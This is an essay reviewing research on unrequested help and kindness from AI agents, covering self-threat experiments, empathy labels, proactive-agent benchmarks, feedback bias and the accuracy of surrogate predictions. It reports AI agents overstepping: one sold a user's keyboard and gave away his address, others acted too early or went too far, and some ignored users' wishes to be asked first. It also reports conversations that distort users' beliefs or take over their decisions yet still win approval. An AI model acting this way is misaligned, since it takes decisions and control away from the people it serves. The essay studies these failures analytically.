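Someone who gets a thank-you email from a program has reason to doubt that anyone meant it. But a program's help might be easier to accept than a colleague's, because the program has no rank in her office and she won't owe it a favour. Researchers have compared help from machines and from people fairly directly for work, but the evidence on kindness is less direct.

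### Taylor and ChatGPT

Harari and Amir asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation for a consulting team. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, who wrote on Microsoft Teams. In half the scenarios, the worker asked for help and the helper agreed. In the other half, the helper offered first, using the same words whether it was Taylor or ChatGPT. Participants then answered questions about self-threat, such as whether the helper made them question their competence, and about whether they would accept the help. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

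| Help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, from Taylor | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Requested, from ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Unrequested, from Taylor | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| Unrequested, from ChatGPT | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Unrequested help was about equally threatening from Taylor and ChatGPT, and the gap of 0.13 could easily be chance. The helper made a difference only when the worker had asked for help. Requested help from Taylor was one point less threatening than unrequested help, but with ChatGPT the difference was only 0.33.

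Harari and Amir's explanation is that asking a colleague for help feels like an ordinary exchange because people can expect to return the help, which they can't expect with ChatGPT. They didn't measure whether participants expected to return anything. Another possible explanation is that workers worry about what others think of people who use AI. One of the five self-threat questions was whether the participant would lose status for using the helper's ideas, and someone could agree with that about ChatGPT without feeling less capable.

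Self-threat also explains only part of the reluctance. Participants were least willing to accept unrequested help from ChatGPT, although Taylor's was at least as threatening. In the statistical model, each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness. Willingness to accept ChatGPT's help was 0.52 points lower when the help was unrequested, and the extra threat accounts for about 0.14 of those points, or roughly a quarter. Distrust of the tool, annoyance at the interruption or a wish to stay in control could account for the rest. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help but not the feeling of threat. Participants who disliked the helper for some other reason may have reported both more threat and less willingness.

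All four averages for self-threat are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not find the help threatening. Whether the help was requested explained less than 1% of the variation in how threatening people found ChatGPT. Most users probably won't feel insulted by an offer of help, though a few might feel strongly insulted.

### What a confirmation prompt changes

Harari and Amir's second experiment, with 571 workers, compared offering help with providing it. The helper was now PPointAI, an imaginary PowerPoint add-on. One group asked it for help. Another group got an offer that ended "Would you like me to proceed?" For the third group, the add-on had already used their data to generate ideas and attached a draft presentation.

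Self-threat averaged 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the finished draft. Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening than requested help, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The study was large enough that, given the spread of the answers, the offer is unlikely to have been less threatening than the draft by more than about 0.2 points. So asking "Would you like me to proceed?" probably does little to make help less hurtful to someone who feels that it questions her ability, because the agent has already suggested that she could use help by the time she reads the question.

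Confirmation prompts can still be useful. The experiment didn't include the kind of act that a prompt is best at preventing, because the draft left the participant's own work unchanged and she could ignore it. Matt Robb's agent sold his keyboard and gave away his address, and a prompt could have stopped both, however he felt about being asked. The experiment also didn't measure reactance, which a prompt might reduce by leaving the decision to the user.

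Participants in both experiments only imagined being helped and said how they would respond. The scenarios differed in tone as well as in who started the exchange. "I took the liberty of helping you with this" is rather forward, and a more polite offer might be received better. Harari and Amir chose a presentation as the task because other people would judge it, and they expect that people might feel less threatened by help with more private or routine work.

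### Helpers that are better at the job

Other experiments suggest which users are most likely to feel threatened. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) tested 199 software developers and found that unrequested help from an agent increased self-threat only if the agent was more competent than the developer. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found in a scenario experiment with 135 people that unrequested help raised self-threat more when the task mattered to the person's identity.

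The result about competence suggests that people may not stop minding unrequested help as agents get better. It also seems to conflict with Fisher and Nadler's finding that aid hurts more when it comes from someone similar. Competition may explain the difference, since a developer may well see a better coding agent as a rival for their job, whereas a chess beginner isn't competing with a grandmaster for one. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, hobbyists should feel less threatened by a skilled agent than professionals do.

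Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, asked 92 people to imagine an assistant called CoCreator taking over a coding task. Those who got the help without asking felt a greater loss of confidence in their own competence than those who had asked for it (4.21 out of 7 versus 3.45) and were less satisfied with the system (3.14 versus 4.23).

These are the largest effects in this group of studies, but the wording of the scenarios may have exaggerated them. In the requested version, the user tells CoCreator that she won't review its code. In the unrequested version, CoCreator remarks that she is taking longer than usual and tells her that she won't be able to review its code. Many programmers would object to that from any helper, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the help being unrequested from the effects of a tactless remark and a ban on checking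 the work.

The loss of confidence was greater among people who knew more about AI. Diebel and colleagues measured the users' knowledge with questions such as whether their friends saw them as an expert on AI, though Harari and Amir describe the result as depending on how much knowledge the AI displays. It isn't clear why people who know more would mind more, and with 92 people the pattern may not replicate.

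Consistent with the other evidence, *The New Social Image*, an experiment on AI at work, reports that people generally felt more ownership, meaning and satisfaction when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. Having an assistant wait for a request is a more sensible way to protect users' pride than making it less competent, because it sacrifices much less of the assistant's usefulness.

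### Proactive assistants in real use

Studies in which people use a proactive assistant are more favourable to it than the imagined scenarios. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave professional developers an assistant that suggested improvements to their code without being asked. It ran inside an editor made by the software company JetBrains, and 15 developers completed the study by using it in their normal work for five days. The assistant made 229 interventions at three kinds of moment:

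| When the assistant stepped in | Times | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit (saving a finished set of changes) | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an unclear request to edit code | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers ignored the remaining suggestions. One compared the suggestions that followed a rejected edit to advertising. Ten of the 15 still thought the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, and several said the assistant had caught mistakes they would have missed. But only four found its suggestions reliable. The study ran in May and June 2025, so that rating is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

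Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy an unrequested suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for a requested one. They take this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to absorb. Part of the gap probably comes from the type of suggestion, because 42% of the requested ones were example snippets the developer had to adapt, compared with 15% of the unrequested ones. Most of the other suggestions were changes the developer could apply directly.

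The study had no comparison group without the assistant, and its participants were regular AI users who had volunteered. It did not measure self-threat or the quality of the finished code. The number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth. Kuo and colleagues cite the eight participants who kept using the assistant after the study as evidence of lasting value, but the ten who did not are a reason for caution.

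An early version of the assistant opened its chat panel by itself, and the seven developers who tried it found this intrusive. They preferred a small notice that let them choose whether to open the chat. So a confirmation prompt can make help less disruptive even if, as in Harari and Amir's experiment, it doesn't make the help less threatening.

Pu, Lazaro and Xia (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found a similar trade-off among 18 people using a programming agent. They worked more efficiently when the agent could start helping by itself than when they had to prompt it, but the unprompted help also disrupted their work. Showing where the agent was and what it was doing reduced the disruption. Kuo and colleagues also cite *Need Help?* (2024) among earlier studies in which suggestions at regular intervals broke people's concentration. Partly for that reason, they tied their own agent's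 suggestions to events such as commits.

The best evidence that waiting for a request leaves some people without help comes from teaching. *Should AI Ask First?* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes an experiment in which 81 people watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem with an AI tutor available. The tutor answered some of them only when asked. For the others, it also started short exchanges at the beginning of new chapters, unless the learner had just been talking to it.

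When the tutor waited, 31.8% of learners never used it, compared with 8.1% when it spoke first. Speaking first also raised the average number of messages exchanged from 2.9 to 10.5, and learners discussed more topics and attempted more answers. But they didn't learn significantly more, and they felt that they had less choice and control. Speaking first therefore looks much more successful when judged by how much people talked to the tutor than by their test scores, although one short video may not be long enough for better study habits to improve those scores.

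### The same words with a different label

The studies so far concern help with a task, where a cold but competent helper can still be useful. Whether the recipient thinks the helper cares may matter more when the help is an act of kindness.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. People who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading it. They rated it lower if they suspected that the person had used AI.

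According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, whether a reply was labelled as human or AI mattered most when the reply emphasised sharing the participant's feelings or caring about her, and made almost no difference when it emphasised understanding. Many participants also chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply at once. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

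The basic result has held up in a replication. Zhao (2025) repeated the first study for a class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, using a newer model and 272 participants. The difference in ratings between the labels was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The original difference means that a random reader who thinks a human wrote the reply would rate it higher than a random reader who thinks an AI did about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Zhao's replication, both groups gave average ratings above 8 out of 10, so the AI label made the replies seem less empathic without making them seem cold.

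*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found weaker effects. Participants read advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote some of the advice and GPT-4 wrote the rest, and the researchers varied the authorship label independently of the real author. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, with 500 people and a reminder of the label on every page, advice labelled as AI-written scored lower for quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and for seeming to share the friend's emotions (3.08 against 3.41).

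Festor and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a bias against AI labels, but they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01. By the more usual standard of 0.05, the label lowered all four ratings in the second experiment and one in the first. The experiments fit Rubin's results better than that conclusion suggests, especially as the researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the first experiment's participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly.

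An agent that signs its emails honestly can't choose its label, so the most useful comparison is between AI advice that people know is from an AI and human advice that they know is from a human. The first experiment gives these averages, out of 5:

| Rating | AI advice, AI label | Human advice, human label |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.91 | 3.64 |
| Understands the friend's feelings | 3.98 | 3.58 |
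| Shares the friend's feelings | 3.23 | 3.46 |
| Wants to engage with empathy | 4.13 | 3.96 |

The AI's writing more than made up for its label on everything except shared feeling. (Festor and colleagues had picked the advice that earlier readers thought sounded most human, so ordinary AI text might do worse.)

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), finds both effects in the wider research. People rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones when they don't know the source, but rate replies lower when they think an AI wrote them, and still tend to prefer empathy from a person. Three of the review's four authors also worked on Rubin's studies. APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column for psychology teachers, reports that the review covered 23 studies and that the most common kind had independent raters judge replies to somebody else's problem. Many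 were short, so they can't show whether the effect of the label fades as people get used to AI.

The label may have this effect because people value empathy partly for the effort behind it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes the view that a friend who listens gives up time and energy, while a chatbot gives up nothing. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that real empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment, and that low-effort or automated empathy is a weaker sign of either. Both explanations would apply to an agent that can write a hundred warm emails in a day and may never contact any of the recipients again.

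### Thanks from a machine

In the main experiment of *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people imagined getting a message from John, a friend they had worked with on a neighbourhood event. For some, a note at the end said that AI had helped write parts of it. The note lowered John's warmth rating from 5.59 to 4.76 out of 7 when he thanked them, and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. It made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed them.

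So the label doesn't simply make people think badly of the sender. Khadpe and colleagues argue that it makes any message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. They had tested this in a smaller experiment by asking how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message, and calculating

score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.50 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. John's apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it.

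This is the closest evidence about an email like the one to Rob Pike, but John is a person who used AI, not an AI. When the researchers asked why he had used it, people most often said he needed help finding the right words, and very few thought he didn't care. That charitable explanation doesn't apply when an agent chooses the recipient, writes the message and sends it with no human involved. If recipients think nobody behind the message feels grateful, they may react more coldly than John's friends did.

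If Kumar and Epley are right that recipients respond to the warmth behind a kind act, Rubin's results suggest that a thank-you email would please people less if an AI agent sent it.

That conclusion is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size is much less certain. Rubin's participants had described something painful and were waiting for an answer, so the replies they received weren't really unrequested. An AI label might matter more in a message nobody expected, because the recipient has to work out why it came. It might matter less if the message is praise, since a person enjoying praise for her work needs sympathy less than one who has just described a loss. Laurie Blake evidently liked the email an agent sent her.

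Thinking of computers and other non-human things in human terms makes people more grateful towards them, according to five experiments with more than 2,000 participants described in The University Network's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature*. An agent could exploit this by writing as though someone's code had moved it to tears, but any extra pleasure would then depend on the recipient believing something that may well be false. A safer message would say something that is true whoever sends it, such as that 40 projects still rely on a function the recipient wrote ten years ago. Rubin's results suggest that an AI label would do less harm to a message like this, which shows understanding of the work, than to one about the sender's feelings.

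Kindness from a machine may also do less to make its recipients generous to others. NTU Singapore's *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026) reports that customers of automated services are less likely to donate or volunteer than customers served by people, because they feel less socially connected. The research is about services such as robot waiters, so it is only weak evidence about favours from AI agents.

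### The missing experiment

A direct test would give people the same unrequested kindness from either a human or an AI agent and measure how they feel. *Human Enough to Be Kind* partly tests this with a survey in which 918 Americans judged 65 kind acts by robots and human versions of the same acts. But the respondents judged descriptions of the acts rather than receiving them, and Kumar and Epley found that people are poor at predicting how a kindness will feel.

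Their cupcake experiment would be easy to adapt. People who had signed up for another study would each get the same small gift. One group would learn that another participant had chosen to give it to them, a second that an AI agent had, and a third that it was payment for taking part. Everyone would then rate their mood, including those who would not have written back to say thank you. Half of each group could get a thank-you note instead of the gift (the payment group's note would be a standard receipt), to show whether attributing the gesture to an AI weakens the effect of a useful gift less than it weakens the effect of kind words.

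Zhao calculates that detecting an effect as large as the one in Rubin's first study takes about 137 people in each of the two groups being compared, so the whole experiment would need roughly 800. If people felt as good about the agent's gift as about the payment, the agent's kindness would add no warmth. If they felt worse, the agent would do better to deliver the gift without the friendly message.

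## How well agents can tell when help is wanted

Unrequested help would cause much less trouble if agents gave it only to people who wanted it. Several research groups have measured how close agents come to doing this, mostly by testing assistants that can read their user's messages and calendar.

### Four hundred everyday situations

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models as assistants to 50 imaginary people. Each person had simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps, along with files and a database. Each faced eight situations in which a need gradually emerged without anyone asking for help. The person might lack something for a future activity, get stuck partway through a task, risk a loss, or have a chance at an optional benefit.

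At each test point, the model saw what had happened so far and could look things up for as long as it liked. It then took one action or did nothing. The researchers sorted the responses into four levels:

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, observation | Looks things up at most | Reads the calendar and stays silent |
| L1, attention | Points something out to the user | Reminds her that she needs supplies for a trip |
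| L2, preparation | Prepares something without committing her to it | Drafts an email |
| L3, execution | Changes her commitments or affects the outside world | Sends the email or pays a bill |

A higher level doesn't mean a better response. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, 800 from each model. They accepted an intervention if it was useful, well supported, well timed and not excessive, and they accepted silence if the agent had good reason to hold back. When they rejected an intervention, they also recorded any problem with its timing or extent.

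The share of acceptable responses ranged from 30.38% to 72.88%. These are the results for six of the models, as shares of all their responses:

| Model | Stayed silent | Wrongly stayed silent | Acted too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
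| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

Of the 3,575 responses that the annotators rejected, 61.20% came too early, went too far or both. Models acted too early almost three times as often as they acted too late.

Of the ten areas, models did worst in social life, where 50.88% of responses were acceptable, and best in household management, where 58.88% were. They were also most likely to take L3 actions in social situations. This ranking might change with other examples, because the gap between areas is fairly small and each area had only five imaginary people.

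One family situation shows how narrow the right action can be. The user's records allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

### Why silence raises the score

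Qwen3.8-27B stayed silent in only three of its 800 responses. It never failed to step in when it should have, so it would get a perfect score if only misses counted, but the annotators rejected about 45% of its interventions. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent 241 times, 182 of them correctly, and the annotators rejected 28% of its interventions.

Pei and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with the less restrained Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same 623 moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often. It gained 6 points from additional acceptable interventions but lost 21 points by intervening when silence would have been right, so its overall score was 15 points lower.

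Deciding to stay silent can take as much work as deciding to help. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran about 17 commands on average before a justified silence and 15 before an accepted intervention. Looking things up also seems to improve the help. Across all models, annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the agent had read something in the user's files or database, and 41% when it hadn't. Comparing responses at the same moments, and allowing for differences between models, reduces that gap to about 9 points.

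Annotators also rejected some well-timed interventions. Among these, 53% of the reminders did too little and 76% of the L3 actions did too much. An agent could avoid some errors of both kinds by giving a detailed reminder and leaving the action to the user.

### What the HALO scores leave out

An AI model wrote HALO's situations, and human reviewers then checked them. The model's instructions required each situation to include a point where help would come too early and another where it would come too late. This makes HALO a demanding test of timing, but the 61.20% partly depends on how many early and late moments the test included. In ordinary life, an assistant also watches through long stretches when nobody needs anything, which gives it many more chances to offer help nobody needs.

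The annotators judged help for imaginary people, who couldn't say whether they wanted it. The annotators also had similar backgrounds. Only one annotator judged each response, so the scores don't show how often two people would agree. Pei and colleagues trained two small AI models on 7,600 of the verdicts and tested them on the other 400. The models matched the annotators 56% and 54.75% of the time. Since annotators accepted about 55% of all responses, a program that accepted every response would have done about as well. The models may have been too weak, or the verdicts may depend heavily on personal taste.

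Each test point also started afresh, so an agent was not penalized for interrupting the same person repeatedly in one day. Every agent was helping its own user, whose records it could search. An agent that writes to strangers has much less information and would presumably do worse.

### Tests based on real behaviour

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) reports a live study in which 16 people judged the help an assistant called SpotMe gave them while they were reasoning something through. Thirteen rated its timing at least 5 out of 7. One felt pressure when it responded while they were still forming a thought, but another wanted it to think further ahead. People can evidently be satisfied with an assistant overall and still find some of its interruptions badly timed.

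*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict when a person was about to turn to an AI system, using recordings of more than 500 hours of real computer work, mostly by students. Each model received the previous five minutes of a recording. People turned to an AI system in about half of the test cases. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model without special training, was right 64.4% of the time. It correctly predicted 81% of the cases where people turned to AI, but it also raised a false alarm in about 52% of the others.

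False alarms matter more when people need help less often. In the full recordings, about a quarter of events involved an AI system. If DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the same hit and false-alarm rates there, only about a third of its offers would come at the right moment. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult moments for the test.

Llama-3.1-8B, an older and fairly small model, improved from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on 741 examples of real behaviour, but only to 62.1% after training on the same number of AI-written examples. However, people count as needing help in the recordings only if they asked an AI for it. This leaves out people who wanted help but didn't ask, who are the main reason for having a proactive assistant.

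A separate program can also decide when the assistant should speak. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* that Qwen3-8B caught 99% of the occasions for help in another benchmark, but only 15% of its suggestions were right. Adding a small program that tracked which files and websites the user returned to raised that share to 57%, and the system still caught 97% of the occasions. Better timing explains only part of these gains. Across 14 models, the full program raised the F1 score by an average of 16.7 points. When the models still received its information about the user's files but made a suggestion at every event, the score fell by only 3.2 points.

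Agents that watch for danger can also intervene too early. In *PASTABench* (2026), 16 models had to interrupt another agent before it did something unsafe. The best model chose the right moment in 40.74% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B interrupted too early more than 60% of the time. Many models seemed to react to alarming words instead of working out what would happen next. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also tests whether agents know when not to act, but only in response to explicit requests.

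### Which mistakes people forgive

Agents can also be too timid. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which simulates a week or more in the lives of users who differ in how far they want an agent to go. Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time, and the other models did worse. When users had told agents to go ahead without asking, the models made no valid attempt to act in 77% of cases. Together with HALO, this suggests that the models' main weakness is in fitting their initiative to the person, and that telling them to do less wouldn't fix it.

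In a companion study, 30 people read scenarios and said how they would respond. They accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7% of responses, but accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even if it would need correcting in the morning. The scenarios exaggerated this contrast somewhat, because in one, accepting immediate help used up AI credits that the user needed for a job application due that day. In a fairer comparison, where immediate help took only ten minutes to review and put no deadline at risk, participants still preferred overnight help in 64.4% of responses.

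The participants were more forgiving of needless questions than of unauthorised actions. When the user had required the agent to get approval first, 68.3% of choices favoured an agent that asked but left the work incomplete over one that did perfect work without asking. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, only 15% favoured an agent that obeyed but left the work incomplete over one that asked needlessly and got everything right.

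Trust also fell more than it recovered. It dropped by an average of 1.86 points out of 5 when an agent first went against the user's preference after respecting it, and rose by 1.27 points when the agent went back to respecting it. The participants were students and professionals who knew AI agents well, and they were imagining a week with one. Even so, the result suggests that a false alarm does lasting harm, because it also makes the next offer of help less welcome.

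### Why feedback misleads

An agent that starts with rough guesses about whether people want help may not correct them, because it learns mostly from the people it helps. Suppose an agent helps only when it estimates that at least 40% of people would welcome help, and it estimates 30% when the true share is 60%. It will stay silent indefinitely, because nobody has a reason to tell it that they wanted help. An agent that overestimates the share gets some evidence of its mistake, because it offers help and people respond.

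That evidence can be badly skewed. Let *p* be the share of recipients who are pleased, *r* the share of pleased recipients who reply, and *s* the share of the others who reply. The share of replies that are positive is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Suppose an agent's help pleases 400 of 1,000 recipients and annoys the other 600. If 10% of the pleased recipients and 2% of the annoyed ones reply, the agent gets 40 thank-yous and 12 complaints. That is 77% approval, although most recipients disliked the help. Sending more messages would only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure.

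An agent can learn when it should have offered help by occasionally asking a few users whether they would have wanted help when it stayed silent. If a user has agreed to let it watch, it could also notice when she looks for help elsewhere, which the *ProAgentBench* recordings capture. Neither method works well for strangers, since the agent would have to contact or monitor people who may want nothing to do with it.

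AI models that stand in for users can fail to penalize agents for overstepping. In Proactivity-Gym, AI judges rated agents as highly trustworthy even when they ignored the user's wishes about asking first. Oh and colleagues found that the scores followed the quality of the work much more closely than respect for those wishes. An agent trained on such scores could become very competent and still keep overstepping.

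### Approval can reward the wrong thing

Even honest feedback from everyone would be misleading if people approved of help that was bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using AI models to screen and classify them so that researchers didn't have to read them. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower a user:

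- It could distort her beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- It could replace her moral judgement with the AI's.
- It could lead her to hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

The classifier rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

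To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was still above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs, often expressions of regret, of having acted against their own values or judgement.

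User approval reveals some harm, but only when people notice it and return to report it. Someone who regrets sending an AI-written message may never reopen the conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind companies use to score responses during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

These ratings can't show that users liked the disempowering parts, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Users had also mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, and people may be quicker to object to help they didn't request. But an agent that learns from thumbs-up ratings could still learn to take over more of a user's personal decisions, particularly if the user is grateful not to have to make them.

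### How well relatives predict a person's wishes

Even close relatives don't know each other's wishes perfectly, so it would be unfair to expect agents to. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative or someone the patient has chosen what the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers test these predictions by asking patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and separately asking the relatives to guess the answers.

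*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of people, and found that the predictions were right 68% of the time. People the patient had chosen did no better than other relatives, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy was 79% for questions about the patient's current health but only 58% for situations involving dementia. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found median agreement of 71%.

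Talking with a patient about treatment may mostly make relatives feel better informed. *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which the only apparent effect of such discussions was that relatives were less likely to say they didn't know what the patient would want. An agent that has read years of someone's messages could likewise become more confident about what that person wants without becoming more accurate.

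Predictions can also be highly accurate overall and still miss most of the people who would refuse. A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Their relatives predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time, but only because nearly everyone wanted the drug. The relatives identified just one of the five patients who would have refused it. Guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Similarly, an agent could report that 96% of its users welcomed its help while misjudging almost everyone who didn't.

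Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. An agent relying on a perfect record of what patients wanted last year would therefore still give some unwelcome help.

### Language models do about as well

Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4, given a sample of each patient's earlier answers, predicted their choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy, about the same as relatives. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, though people are more likely to agree with a system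 if they see its answer before giving their own.

Language models don't always make good use of what they know about a person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave them 20 examples of an individual's moral choices, but they became little or no better at predicting that person's next choices. A simple statistical model fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on medical decisions in which patients had stated their values. The models acknowledged those values every time but moved their recommendations by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Similarly, an agent may acknowledge that a user hates interruptions and still interrupt her.

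Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such predictions are rarely worth making. If a patient's messages contain evidence of what she wants, people can read it directly, and if they don't, the model can only guess from what similar people want. This applies quite well to an agent that writes to strangers. If a maintainer's contribution guide doesn't make clear whether she wants help, the agent shouldn't mistake a fluent guess for knowledge. The argument is weaker for an assistant with years of a user's records, since it may find patterns that nobody has time to look for.

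### How many mistakes each kind of help can tolerate

Whether 70% accuracy is good enough depends on the help. Horvitz's rule for LookOut implies that help does more good than harm as long as the unwanted share stays below *b* / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is its worth if wanted and *c* its harm if unwanted. The values below are only illustrative, with pleasure and annoyance converted into minutes:

| Help | Worth if wanted | Harm if unwanted | Highest tolerable share unwanted |
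|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prepared overnight | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 89% |
| Reminder during work | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Thank-you note to a stranger | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 33% |
| Message sent in the user's name | 5 minutes | 3 hours | 3% |
| Warning of a serious loss | 20 hours | 10 minutes | 99% |

Annotators rejected 28% of the interventions by HALO's best model. Some of the rejected interventions were wanted but came too late or did too little, so this is only a rough guide to how much of an agent's help is unwanted. At that rate, overnight drafts are clearly worthwhile and reminders probably are. Reminders would be barely worth having from a weaker model such as Qwen3.8-27B, since annotators rejected 45% of its interventions.

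To send messages in the user's name, an agent would need an error rate about a tenth of the best model's. It can avoid most of the harm of an unwanted message by showing her a draft first, and it needs her permission to send the message anyway.

Sending thank-you notes to strangers seems risky for an AI agent. Even relatives wrongly predict what a patient wants about a third of the time, and an agent usually knows far less about a stranger than relatives know about the patient.

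The table would require only 1% of warnings to be real, which is too low in practice because people stop reading warnings that are nearly always wrong. The person who checks a warning may also not be the person it protects. The maintainers of curl paused security reports for a month even though about 15% of them were real.
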